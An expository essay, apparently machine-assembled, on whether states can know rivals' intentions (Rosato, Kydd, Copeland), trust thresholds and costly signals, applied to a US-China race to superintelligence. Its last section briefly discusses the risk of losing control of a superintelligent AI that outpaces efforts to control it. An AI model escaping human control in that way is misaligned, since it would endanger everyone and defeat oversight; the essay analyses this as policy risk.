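# Uncertainty about other states' intentions and the AI race

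## Rosato's claim that states cannot be confident of each other's intentions

In international relations theory, the problem of other states' intentions is whether a government can learn what its rivals plan to do with their power, and how sure it can be of the answer. A government that trusts a hostile rival may be unprepared for an attack. Mistrusting a harmless rival is also dangerous, because it may start a downward spiral in relations or even a preventive war, as Rostoks (2017) points out in *Identifying intentions*.

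The United States and China now face the same problem as they compete to build ever more capable artificial intelligence. Their competition may lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all strategically important tasks. Whether either country could slow down, alone or by agreement, depends partly on how confident it can be about the other's plans. Some political scientists hold that it can be confident of very little. Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame has defended this view most fully, first in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", an article in *International Security* (Winter 2014/15), and then in a 2021 book. If Rosato is right, it becomes urgent to work out how much confidence a state needs before it can safely hold back.

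### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Rosato belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics chiefly by power and insecurity. Realists start from anarchy, which they define as the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. The term does not imply disorder. A state that fears its neighbour has to protect itself because, unlike a citizen, it has no police to call.

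Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe. Suppose a country buys missiles to deter an attack. Its neighbour sees that the missiles could also support an invasion, so it buys some too. The first country then concludes that it was right to worry, and the cycle can continue for decades even if neither government wants a war.

Realists disagree about how severely the dilemma constrains great powers, the few states strong enough to threaten one another. Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argue that uncertainty under anarchy drives great powers to seek as much power as they can. Defensive realists argue that states seek security and can often get it through restraint. Both camps accept that a state can never be certain what another will do, but they disagree about how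 much it can find out and how a prudent government should act on incomplete knowledge.

Irfan (2023), in the review *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, notes that structural realists treat uncertainty among great powers as an axiom. Rosato instead tries to derive it from the kind of information that states can and cannot get. His argument requires only that states cannot tell whether others are aggressive. It does not require any state to be aggressive, although Rostoks cites one reading of offensive realism on which they all are.

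### Intentions, goals and the meaning of "confident"

Rosato defines an intention as an action that a state plans to take under certain circumstances. Intentions differ from goals, which are what the state wants and in Rosato's usage include interests, motives and preferences. They also differ from capabilities, which are what the state is able to do. For example, two governments may both want a secure northern border and have identical armies, but their intentions differ if one plans to negotiate a treaty and the other plans to seize the hills beyond the border.

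Rosato condensed the argument for a wider audience in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). In the brief, "intentions" means only a state's plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Current intentions are the plans a state has now, and future intentions are the plans it will have after it rethinks its current ones.

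Rosato claims that great powers cannot be *confident* that their peers are benign, and that the evidence available to them reduces their uncertainty only marginally. This is a good deal stronger than the truism that no state can be certain of another's intentions. The dispute therefore depends on what "confident" means, and the brief gives no number for it. Rostoks takes offensive realists to mean something like near certainty, and reports their critics' complaint that this standard is too high. If confidence means 99 per cent, Rosato's claim is easy to believe, but a government might reasonably cooperate on less, just as banks lend without being certain that borrowers will repay. The claim has much larger consequences if confidence means something like 70 per cent, but it is then much harder to defend.

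### Private plans and ambiguous evidence

Rosato first argues that plans about using force are private information, known only to the state that has them. He adds in the Belfer Center brief that this is true even of open democracies such as the United States. A handful of people know the plans, and they want to keep them secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if questioned.

Irfan questions the book's idea that a state's intentions are held in the minds of a few leaders. Intention is a concept from philosophy and psychology, where it applies to individuals, so it is unclear whether, or how, a group of leaders can share a single intention. If the leaders disagree, there may be no settled plan for a rival to discover. This hardly helps the optimist, because a plan that does not yet exist is even harder to learn than a secret one.

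Most scholars who think that states can read each other grant the point about secrecy and turn to indirect evidence. The logic of such evidence is easy to state. A clue is informative only to the extent that benign and hostile states would produce it at different rates:

odds of "benign" after the clue = odds before × (probability of the clue if benign ÷ probability of the clue if hostile)

If the two probabilities are equal, the clue changes nothing. Rosato does not use this notation, but it captures his objection to one kind of evidence after another, which is that the evidence fits both peaceful and aggressive plans.

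Many realists say that states seeking security tend to be peaceful and states seeking hegemony, or dominance over their region, tend to be aggressive. Rosato replies that goals are hard to establish. Historians who have the archives and know the outcome still debate whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony in Europe. He also argues that knowing a state's goal would not establish what it plans to do, because a state that wants only to be safe may decide to eliminate its rivals to become safe. The second reply is stronger because it follows directly from the distinction between goals and intentions, and better intelligence about goals would not answer it.

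Arms reductions look more promising as evidence of intentions, since a state planning an attack would be unlikely to start by disarming. Rosato objects that great powers seldom make deep cuts, because cuts may leave them vulnerable and signal a lack of resolve, and that the historical record contains little meaningful restraint. This shows that such evidence is rare, but a real cut would still be informative because disarming is dangerous.

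A state could take the less drastic course of buying mainly defensive weapons, but Rosato doubts that anyone can tell which weapons are defensive. He cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, where governments failed to agree on the distinction. Great powers also need a mix of forces for their several missions, so they cannot design an arsenal to reassure others. Rostoks reports a similar finding by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, that before both world wars the European powers misjudged whether military conditions favoured attack or defence.

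Rosato overstates his case about international institutions. He writes that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations did not require explicit renunciations of force and did not allow penalties against those who broke the rules. Yet Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force, and the League imposed economic sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia. Rosato's argument in the same passage that nobody can force a powerful state to keep the rules it signs is sounder. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any measure against themselves. Since membership barely constrains a would-be aggressor among them, other states can infer very little from it about a permanent member's intentions.

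Finally, Rosato allows that a state's record of threats and wars is a guide to its plans if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same domestic and international conditions. He thinks this almost never holds. But a record can still be useful evidence after conditions change. One from five years ago under the same leader is surely better evidence than one from fifty years ago under a different regime, and a theory about degrees of confidence should account for that difference.

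### The objections of Haas and Owen

Ideology and democracy are the most sharply disputed clues to a state's intentions. Four scholars answered Rosato's article in *International Security* a year after it appeared, in an exchange of letters by Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Two of them, Mark Haas and John Owen, have built theories on the idea that a state's beliefs reveal how it will behave towards others.

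Haas's theory concerns ideological distance, the gap between the principles by which two governments rule at home. As Rostoks summarises it, the greater the distance, the more likely the two are to see each other as threatening, while a small distance leads to security. Two monarchies or two communist states can be close, just as two liberal ones can. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), Haas attributes the effect partly to leaders' fear that the success of a rival ideology abroad will encourage its followers at home. Leaders also expect governments with opposed principles to become enemies sooner or later.

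Owen's theory, from a 1994 article on how liberalism produces peace among democracies, is narrower. Liberals believe that people everywhere want safety and prosperity and that war serves neither, so they expect a state governed by liberal principles to be peaceful towards them. They do not expect this of states they regard as illiberal. Being a democracy therefore does not help a state whose neighbours do not see it as liberal. Elections and a free press make it hard for a leader to fight a country that the public regards as a fellow liberal state.

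In the Belfer Center brief, Rosato argues that neither ideology nor democracy makes states confident of each other's intentions. The main evidence against ideology is the First World War, in which Rosato counts Germany as a liberal great power that fought four others, Britain, France, Italy and the United States. Rosato adds that arguments from ideology neglect nationalism, the most powerful ideology of the modern period. Nationalist states expect one another to act selfishly, which may or may not mean peacefully. In democracies, leaders can get round a reluctant public because they have a reputation for expertise in foreign affairs, information that others lack, and authority over security policy. Rosato concludes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, a case he had been making since 2003, when the *American Political Science Review* published "The Flawed Logic of Democratic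 Peace Theory".

The German example depends on counting Germany in 1914 as a liberal democracy, which is contestable. Germany had an elected parliament, but the chancellor answered to the emperor, who also commanded the army. A follower of Owen can say that Britain and the United States did not regard such a state as one of their own, in which case the war is no counterexample. The remark that democracies are no more peaceful than other states does not refute Owen either, because his claim is about how liberal democracies treat each other and is compatible with their fighting everybody else. The point about nationalism is a stronger objection, since it offers a reason why shared principles might fail to produce trust even between states that recognise each other as liberal democracies.

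In 1895 and 1896 Britain and the United States came close to a confrontation over Venezuela's border, then settled the dispute. Owen credits the restraint partly to Americans who had come to see Britain as a democracy. Rosato's book covers the same years but explains Britain's later accommodation differently. In Irfan's summary, Britain was overstretched and had other adversaries, while the United States was distant and not a first-rank threat. Britain therefore stopped competing because it lacked resources, and it never came to trust the Americans. The two explanations could both be true, so this is a poor case for proving either that trust is impossible or that ideology created it.

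Haas and Owen also argue, in a passage that Rostoks quotes, that states "frequently make major errors in judging others' capabilities". Watching what a rival can do, the natural policy if its intentions are unreadable, therefore relies on fallible evidence too. Governments accept that fallibility when they plan their armies, and it is fair to ask why they should be so much less willing to accept it in evidence about intentions.

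Even if Haas and Owen are right, however, their theories give little reason to expect trust between the United States and China. Both theories allow for trust between governments with similar principles, but they predict suspicion between a liberal democracy and a communist one-party state.

### Misrepresentation and the future

Rosato next points out that states choose what to show their rivals. A government planning aggression has reason to look peaceful so that its victim relaxes, while a peaceful government may hide its plans or look more aggressive than it is to deter others. Rosato paraphrases the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal one's capacities, interests and plans until ready to act, and thinks that all states follow it. Because every great power knows this about the others, both friendly and hostile gestures lose some value as evidence of intentions. A state that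 cannot be confident its rival is benign therefore often cannot be confident that it is hostile either.

All of this concerns present plans, which Rosato regards as the smaller half of the problem. Even if a government knew its rival's current intentions perfectly, those intentions could change. New leaders with new ideas may come to power, or the same leaders may change their minds. Shifts in the balance of power, new technology and changes of alliance all give a state reason to revise its plans. Spies cannot discover these future plans because nobody has made them yet. Dale Copeland extends the argument to uncertainty about a rival's future character and circumstances as well as its plans.

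The possibility that intentions will change is the strongest step in Rosato's argument, and objections about ideology do little to weaken it, since ideologies change too. But a state has some influence over what its rival later decides, because Rosato defines intentions as conditional on circumstances, and those circumstances include the other side's conduct. Rostoks cites David Edelstein for the view that states can shape one another's intentions, although Edelstein is sceptical about how well this works on rising great powers. Intentions may also change between close allies, yet allies differ greatly in how much they fear each other's next government, so something other than the possibility of change must explain that difference.

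### What the book adds

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato named the theory "intentions pessimism" and softened its claim slightly, to say that great powers can "rarely if ever" be confident that their peers have benign intentions. The book reorganises the argument around two kinds of information. First-hand information is access to a state's actual ideas about how it means to behave, which great powers can seldom get. Second-hand information is everything related to those ideas, namely the state's declarations, interests and actions. Great powers have plenty of it, but it is unreliable because it is consistent with both benign and malign intent. There is no first-hand information about the future, and second-hand information about it is the least reliable.

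The chapter *Against Optimism* addresses arguments that states can be more confident of each other's intentions than Rosato claims. One is that many weak clues may add up to strong evidence, even if no single clue reveals much. If each clue is one and a half times as likely to come from a benign state as from a hostile one, a single clue moves an observer from even odds to a 60 per cent probability that the state is benign. Ten independent clues multiply the odds by about 58, raising the probability above 98 per cent.

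Rosato rejects this argument, like the others, as flawed in both logic and evidence. There is good reason to be wary of it, because the calculation works only if the clues are independent. If a government arranges its speeches, treaty signatures and troop movements to create a single impression, ten clues may be worth little more than one. But other clues, such as budgets, factory output, defectors' memoirs and quarrels inside a ruling party, are difficult to stage together over many years. That difficulty surely varies from state to state, so the chapter's conclusion that trust between great powers is "almost impossible" seems too strong.

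The larger part of the book is historical. Rosato re-examines five pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other:

- Bismarck's Germany and Russia, 1871–90
- the United States and Britain, 1895–1906, the years of their "great rapprochement"
- France and Germany, 1919–30
- the United States and Japan, also 1919–30
- the United States and the Soviet Union, 1985–90, as the Cold War wound down

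These cases are a sensible choice because optimists feel surest about them. If the leaders were wary even here, the optimists have little support left for their view. Rosato finds that the leaders in every pair were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result. Irfan finds this persuasive but questions whether the failing Soviet Union still counted as a great power.

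Later events also partly support Rosato. Germany and Russia were at war by 1914, Germany and France by 1939, and Japan and the United States by 1941. A French official who judged German intentions peaceful in 1928 might have been right at the time. These wars fit the claim that present goodwill guarantees little about the future. But Britain and the United States have not fought since, and decades of fear between them would have been needless.

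### From uncertainty to conflict

Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, it and the United States are "destined" for intense security competition. Each would strengthen its forces and alliances in response to the other, leading to arms races, crises and possibly war. In the 2015 Belfer Center brief, Rosato already saw signs of this competition in the Obama administration's military and diplomatic "pivot" to Asia and in China's growing assertiveness. The book's closing chapter, *On the United States and China*, extends the account to 2000–2020 and argues that Washington had begun to compete because it was acutely uncertain about Beijing's intentions.

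Rosato's prediction varies in strength. The brief ends by calling great power conflict in Asia "destiny", while the chapter forecasts considerably more intense competition and a higher chance of war. The chapter's claim is about likelihood and is much easier to accept. Uncertainty alone is not enough to turn competition into war. By Rosato's account, the states in all five pairs in the book were uncertain of each other's intentions, yet no pair went to war with each other in the years he studies.

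The argument also lacks a premise linking uncertainty to competition. A government that cannot be confident its rivals are benign still needs a view about how bad each possible mistake would be before it can conclude that it must arm. The missing premise is roughly that trusting a hostile rival is so much worse than competing needlessly with a harmless one that a state should compete whenever it isn't confident. Rostoks attributes a strong version of this to Mearsheimer and Rosato, that states have to assume the worst. In the brief, Rosato makes the milder claim that uncertain states regard any adverse shift in military power as threatening. But a conclusion as strong as "virtually inevitable" needs something close to the strong version.

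States do not always act as if they accepted Rosato's claim. Britain stopped competing with the United States while still uncertain about American intentions, because it had more pressing rivals and limited means. Rostoks examines Latvia, which let its defence spending fall after joining NATO in 2004 despite its worries about Russia. Latvia was not a great power and had allies to protect it, so its case does not refute Rosato. But both cases show that governments weigh uncertainty against what arming costs, who else might attack, and how soon help would come.

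The premise is most plausible where a single misjudgement would be fatal, and least plausible where a state that had trusted wrongly would notice in time to respond. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, the other two critics in the 2015/16 exchange, deny that it holds generally. They argue that a rational state should cooperate once it thinks the other side is likely enough to reciprocate, and that this threshold can be well below near certainty.

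## Kydd, Copeland and the confidence that cooperation needs

A government that cannot be confident about a rival's intentions can plan as if the rival were hostile, or it can estimate how likely hostility is and weigh that risk against the drawbacks of guarding against it. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks divided realists along this line. Neorealists, the followers of Kenneth Waltz, hold that states base their actions on the mere possibility of war, while those he calls postclassical realists hold that states respond to its probability.

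A state that reacts to any possible threat, however unlikely, budgets for military readiness ahead of economic growth whenever the two conflict, as North Korea has done, while one that reacts to probabilities will accept some danger for a large enough economic gain. Brooks's examples of the second approach include Britain in the mid-1930s, which also shows that accepting the danger can turn out badly.

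Neorealists give three reasons for assuming the worst: war can destroy a state, nobody can be completely certain of another state's intentions, and only a state's own precautions reliably protect it. Brooks replies that all three can be true without compelling a rational state to assume the worst. Homeowners can't predict fires either, but they still decide how much insurance to buy. Worst-case reasoning is therefore an extra assumption about how fearful states are, and Brooks thinks it explains most of what neorealists attribute to anarchy. Shiping Tang came to a similar view in "Fear in International Politics" (2008), arguing that theorists have only two positions on how to cope with fear of others' intentions, and that neither follows from their other assumptions.

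### The trust threshold

Game theory gives a way to work out how much confidence is enough. Suppose that two states must each decide whether to cooperate, say by holding back a new weapon, or to defect by building it. Call the value of mutual cooperation R, of being exploited S, of exploiting the other side T, and of mutual defection P. If p is the probability that the other side cooperates, a state does better by cooperating when

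pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability at which cooperating is the better choice:

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

P − S is what a state loses by cooperating with a defector, and R − T is what it gains by joining a cooperator instead of exploiting one. The formula assumes that both are positive, so each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt. If a state would rather exploit a cooperator than join it (T > R), and also prefers mutual defection to being exploited (P > S), no amount of trust will make it cooperate in a single play.

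The threshold varies enormously with the payoffs. In these examples R is 10 and T is 2.

| Being exploited (S) | Mutual defection (P) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −100 | 1 | 93% |
| −100 | −50 | 86% |
| −100 | −90 | 56% |

In the first case, a state should cooperate even if it thinks the odds are almost eight to one that the other side will defect. Restraint would be the better policy even if Rosato is right that the state cannot be confident of its rival's intentions. When exploitation would be a catastrophe, the same state needs to be nearly certain that its rival will cooperate, and Rosato's conclusion follows without any worst-case assumption. The last two rows illustrate a point Charles Glaser has made since "Realists as Optimists" (1994), that competition is dangerous too. If an arms race is nearly as bad as being exploited, a state gains little safety by defecting,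 so the threshold for cooperating falls.

The probability in the formula is the chance that the other side will cooperate, which differs from the chance that it is benign because a benign state may defect out of fear. A state therefore needs more trust in its rival when the rival may be afraid. If benign states cooperate only 80 per cent of the time and hostile ones never do, a state with a threshold of 50 per cent has to be 62.5 per cent sure that its rival is benign.

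### How a costly signal separates the types

Andrew Kydd (2000) set out how a state could supply that trust. Any state can claim to be benign, so a state has to send a costly signal, an act that would hurt a hostile state more than a benign one. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They probably are, because both kinds of state suffer if a rival exploits their restraint, but the hostile kind also gives up a chance to exploit the rival.

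The odds rule for clues also applies to signals. Suppose an observer thinks a state is 50 per cent likely to be benign, and the state sends a signal that 80 per cent of benign states and 20 per cent of hostile ones send. The signal raises the probability that the state is benign to 80 per cent, and a second, independent signal of the same quality raises it to 94 per cent, just above the 93 per cent threshold in the table. If 70 per cent of hostile states imitate the signal, rather than 20 per cent, one signal raises the probability only to 53 per cent, and reaching 93 per cent takes about nineteen independent signals.

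Rosato, Kydd and Glaser can all accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about how often hostile states imitate the signals of benign ones. Rosato thinks that the available signals hardly distinguish the two types, while Kydd and Glaser think that some distinguish them well.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game whose payoffs show when a hostile player no longer gains by imitating a benign one. In each of two rounds, paired players chose whether to cooperate or defect. In the second round, a "benign" player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. A "hostile" player earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. First-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by α, which set how much was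 at stake in that round.

Suppose that each player has a one in three chance of being benign. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents times α, whatever the partner does. In return, the player gets a chance to exploit a trusting partner later. This is worth an extra 67 cents if the partner is benign and nothing otherwise, or 22 cents on average. A hostile player therefore gains from posing as friendly only if α is below two-thirds.

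A benign player who cooperates first gains 33 cents times α against a benign partner and loses the same amount against a hostile one. Hostile partners are twice as common, so the average loss is 11 cents times α. In return, the player can expect to gain the same 22 cents from cooperating with a benign partner in the second round. Cooperating first is therefore worth the risk as long as α is below 2. When α is between two-thirds and 2, benign players cooperate and hostile players defect, so the first move reveals whether a player is benign or hostile.

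Kydd concludes that some such range exists however mistrustful the two sides are at first, and that deeper mistrust only requires smaller first steps. The same calculation confirms this, but the range shrinks as trust falls. If only one player in ten is benign, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. No government could measure the stakes of a treaty that precisely, so the result may be of little use when trust is very low, even though it still holds.

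### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, over 18 sessions at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random. It told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds, but not the partner's actual type. The multiplier α ranged from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players could earn 50 cents by guessing their partner's type, and they stated how sure they were. By the formula above, the second-round payoffs give a trust threshold of 50 per cent.

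The results were in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2, so costlier signals were better evidence of benign intentions. Pairs of benign players also reached cooperation most often at intermediate stakes.

Fully rational benign pairs would have cooperated in the second round every time in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. But the actual rate of cooperation peaked at just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust, and at 54 per cent when two-thirds of players were benign. When only a third were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

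Caution about other people's mistakes does not fully explain the shortfall. Benign players defected 43.4 per cent of the time in first rounds where cooperating would have been rational given how the others actually behaved. In one such condition, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65. When benign players should have cooperated in the first round, those who defected were also less likely to guess their partner's type correctly (65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated).

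This partly supports offensive realism, since benign players often competed needlessly. But Rosato attributes such competition to uninformative evidence, whereas here the evidence was good and many players gave it too little weight. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to worst-case thinking, but that anarchy does not force it on everyone. It is hard to know how far this applies to governments, which have professional analysts and interact over many more than two rounds. The worst outcome for a trusting player was earning nothing, so the experiment also provides little evidence about choices in which misplaced trust would be disastrous.

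### The Soviet retreat, 1985–90

The end of the Cold War is the main historical test of the theory. Mikhail Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 committed the Soviet Union to little. In 1987 it accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and gave up far more of them than the United States did. In 1988 it began to leave Afghanistan, and that December Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. In 1989 it let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd, who returned to the case in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), reads the steps from 1987 on as costly signals. He argues that an expansionist leader would not have taken them, and that they eventually persuaded even suspicious Americans.

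Rosato includes the same years among the cases in which leaders stayed acutely uncertain and went on competing. A pessimist can point out that a hostile state running short of money would also cut its forces, so that it could recover and compete again later. In their 1985–87 estimates, American intelligence analysts similarly judged that Gorbachev wanted a pause in which to preserve Soviet influence and military power.

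If economic weakness explains the retreat, earlier Soviet leaders who saw the weakness should have started it. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* relays a similar objection from the historian Mark Kramer. Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 show deep worry about Soviet relative power, yet in Kramer's view none of Brezhnev, Andropov or Chernenko would have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. This suggests that the steps revealed something about Gorbachev himself, though economic pressure was also greater by 1988 than in 1980.

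Giving up Eastern Europe was also stronger evidence of benign intentions than the missile and troop cuts. A state planning to recover and compete again might well have made those cuts, but it would have needed to keep Eastern Europe as a buffer. Kydd therefore has the stronger argument about 1989. But great powers rarely give up so much, and a rival may provide evidence this strong only when it is already too weak to be much of a threat.

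Gorbachev faced the same problem from the other side, since the cuts left the Soviet Union more exposed to the West. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, attributes Gorbachev's choices partly to growing trust, and argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as the story of how that trust grew.

### Who reads the signals

Kydd's model treats each state as a single observer. But Keren Yarhi-Milo, who went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), found that people in the same government looked at different evidence and drew different conclusions from it. President Reagan still thought Soviet intentions were expansionist until mid-1987. He changed his mind in 1988 because of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections, and his liking for Gorbachev, whom he met at four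 summits. Secretary of State George Shultz changed his view in the same way, but Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, did not. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

The intelligence agencies had spent decades learning to count Soviet missiles and divisions, and they inferred Soviet intentions from the totals. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell they still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Yarhi-Milo also found that their reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projections to infer intentions.

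Yarhi-Milo's British case shows the danger of leaders trusting their own impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his sister in a letter that Hitler seemed to be someone who kept his promises. That impression was wrong, although Reagan later used much the same method successfully.

These findings are awkward for both camps. Presidents and prime ministers did try to judge intentions, and did not just assume the worst, as offensive realists say they should. But a state that sends a costly signal cannot be sure what effect it will have. An arms cut that impresses the analysts may not impress a president, and an official like Weinberger will treat any gesture as equally likely from a friend or an enemy.

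### Reassurance from a rising state

The Soviet Union was declining when it made its concessions. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why a rising power finds it harder to reassure other states. While it is still weak, it has good reason to behave well whatever it wants, because stronger states could punish it. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it has the power to ignore them. Yoder contrasts this with threats, which growing power makes more believable, because a rising state will be readier to fight as it gets stronger.

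Yoder finds two further obstacles. First, the usual gestures of reassurance leave even an honest sender more vulnerable, so benign states hesitate to make them, which makes it easier for hostile states to blend in. Second, the receiver may not know which issue a friendly or unfriendly act is about. In Yoder's example, the United States and China bargain openly over Taiwan, while Washington remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider economic order. Even on Taiwan, the two sides disagree about who is defecting. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) notes that each accuses the other of straining the status quo. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than earlier models suggested, not that it is impossible.

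Rosato's strongest point is that intentions can change. Suppose that a benign state has a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, and that a hostile state never turns benign again. After ten years, 60 per cent of the states that began benign are still benign. An observer who was 80 per cent confident at the start that a state was benign is now 48 per cent confident, and one who was completely certain falls below the 93 per cent threshold within two years.

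The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. At 1 per cent a year, 90 per cent of benign states remain so after a decade. A state also does not usually have to settle its policy for ten years at once. If it could notice a change and rearm within twelve months, it would need confidence about roughly the next twelve months, and at 5 per cent a year that confidence falls only from 100 to 95 per cent. Rosato's argument from the future is thus strongest where a state cannot reverse its restraint in time.

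### Copeland's rival theory

Dale Copeland, who took no part in Rosato's exchange of letters with Glaser and colleagues, offers a rival theory of conflict in his books. He accepts that states cannot rule out a rival turning hostile later. But if that uncertainty is always present, it cannot explain why Britain and Germany fought in 1914 and not in 1900. The explanation has to be something that varies, and Copeland proposes changes in the power and trade that leaders expect.

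In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects a steep decline and attacks while it still can. In 1914, for example, German leaders believed that within a few years Russia's growing army and railways would make it too strong to defeat.

*Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) extends the argument to trade. A country that depends on foreign oil or markets has a reason to keep the peace as long as it expects to keep its access to them, and a reason to fight if it expects to lose it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of summer 1941, and it attacked in December as its reserves ran down. Copeland explains the end of the Cold War in a similar way. The Soviet economy needed Western goods and technology, and the prospect of getting them gave Gorbachev a reason to make concessions.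 Benjamin Fordham, reviewing the book in a 2016 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, says the idea that leaders worry about future access to vital markets is sensible.

The Japanese case is also open to objection, because Washington imposed the embargo after Japan had invaded China and moved into southern Indochina. Japanese aggression therefore helped cause the loss of trade that is meant to explain it. A deeper difficulty is that expecting another country to go on selling oil requires a belief about its future intentions. The leaders in Copeland's theory must then be making, and acting on, estimates that Rosato says they can rarely make with confidence.

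That may be the most useful part of the theory. If a rival's prospects affect its plans, the yearly chance of its turning hostile varies rather than staying at 5 per cent. It should rise when the rival expects to lose something it cannot do without, such as oil in 1941 or advanced chips now. The state that controls the supply therefore has some influence over that chance.

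## Does uncertainty about China's intentions justify racing to superintelligence?

American advocates of a race to superintelligence want more than influence over China's plans. They want the United States to be safe whatever those plans turn out to be. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States cannot know what China would do with superintelligence.
2. The first country to build it gains a decisive advantage over all the others.
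3. Coming second is intolerable, because the loser's survival would depend on the winner's goodwill.
4. The United States should therefore race to build it first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicts that states with superintelligence will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". That same year, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

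This literature mostly doesn't draw on Rosato, and some of it starts from a stronger premise than uncertainty. Aschenbrenner fears, among other things, that a dictatorship would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. The argument from uncertainty has a weaker premise and is harder to answer, because it would still hold if there were good evidence that China's present leaders mean no harm.

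But the three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. They leave out how racing affects the chances of war and accidents, and they apply equally to China, which cannot know what the United States would do with superintelligence either.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) grants the premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they count against racing. It also gives an example of why a state might race anyway. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own state's survival counts these outcomes as equally bad, so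 it builds superintelligence because the risk is lower.

In the example, if the United States is sure to build superintelligence first, building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster whatever China does, while holding back is disastrous only if China builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice once the United States is more than 90 per cent confident that China will hold back too. In the example it is 80 per cent confident, so building is the better choice. If the risk of losing control were 30 per cent, the threshold would fall to 70 per cent, and the United States would hold back.

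The example also leaves out war. If building carried a separate 11 per cent chance of provoking a war as bad as the other disasters, the two options would be equally dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is serious, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories to prevent it. They see three ways to avoid such a war: the rival fails to grasp what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race. The first contradicts the case for racing, and the second is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third requires a close race, which would undercut Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could use a healthy lead to work on safety.

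They add that if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, loss of control is more likely. To overwhelm every other military and every other advanced AI system, it would have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a successful American project would give a few officials or executives overwhelming power over everyone else in the country.

For these reasons, they describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is read first. Under the usual convention, which puts the row player's payoff first, the lone racer would get 0 and the other state 2, so restraint would be best whatever the rival did and there would be no dilemma.

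In the intended order, these payoffs are the same ones that gave the 11 per cent threshold earlier. They make being exploited only one point worse than a mutual race. But Katzke and Futerman also say that a state at an adversary's mercy is in its worst possible position, which fits better with the payoff of −100 that raised the threshold to 93 per cent.

Opponents of racing can reply that racing should also be assigned much lower values. Suppose a mutual race is worth −50 because of the danger of war, and racing alone is worth −40 because the winner may lose control. The threshold then falls to 50 per cent. Both sides can agree that China's intentions are uncertain but disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much worse being exploited is than racing. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support cooperation, which is true only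 if racing is almost as bad as losing.

### When a well-meaning rival is dangerous

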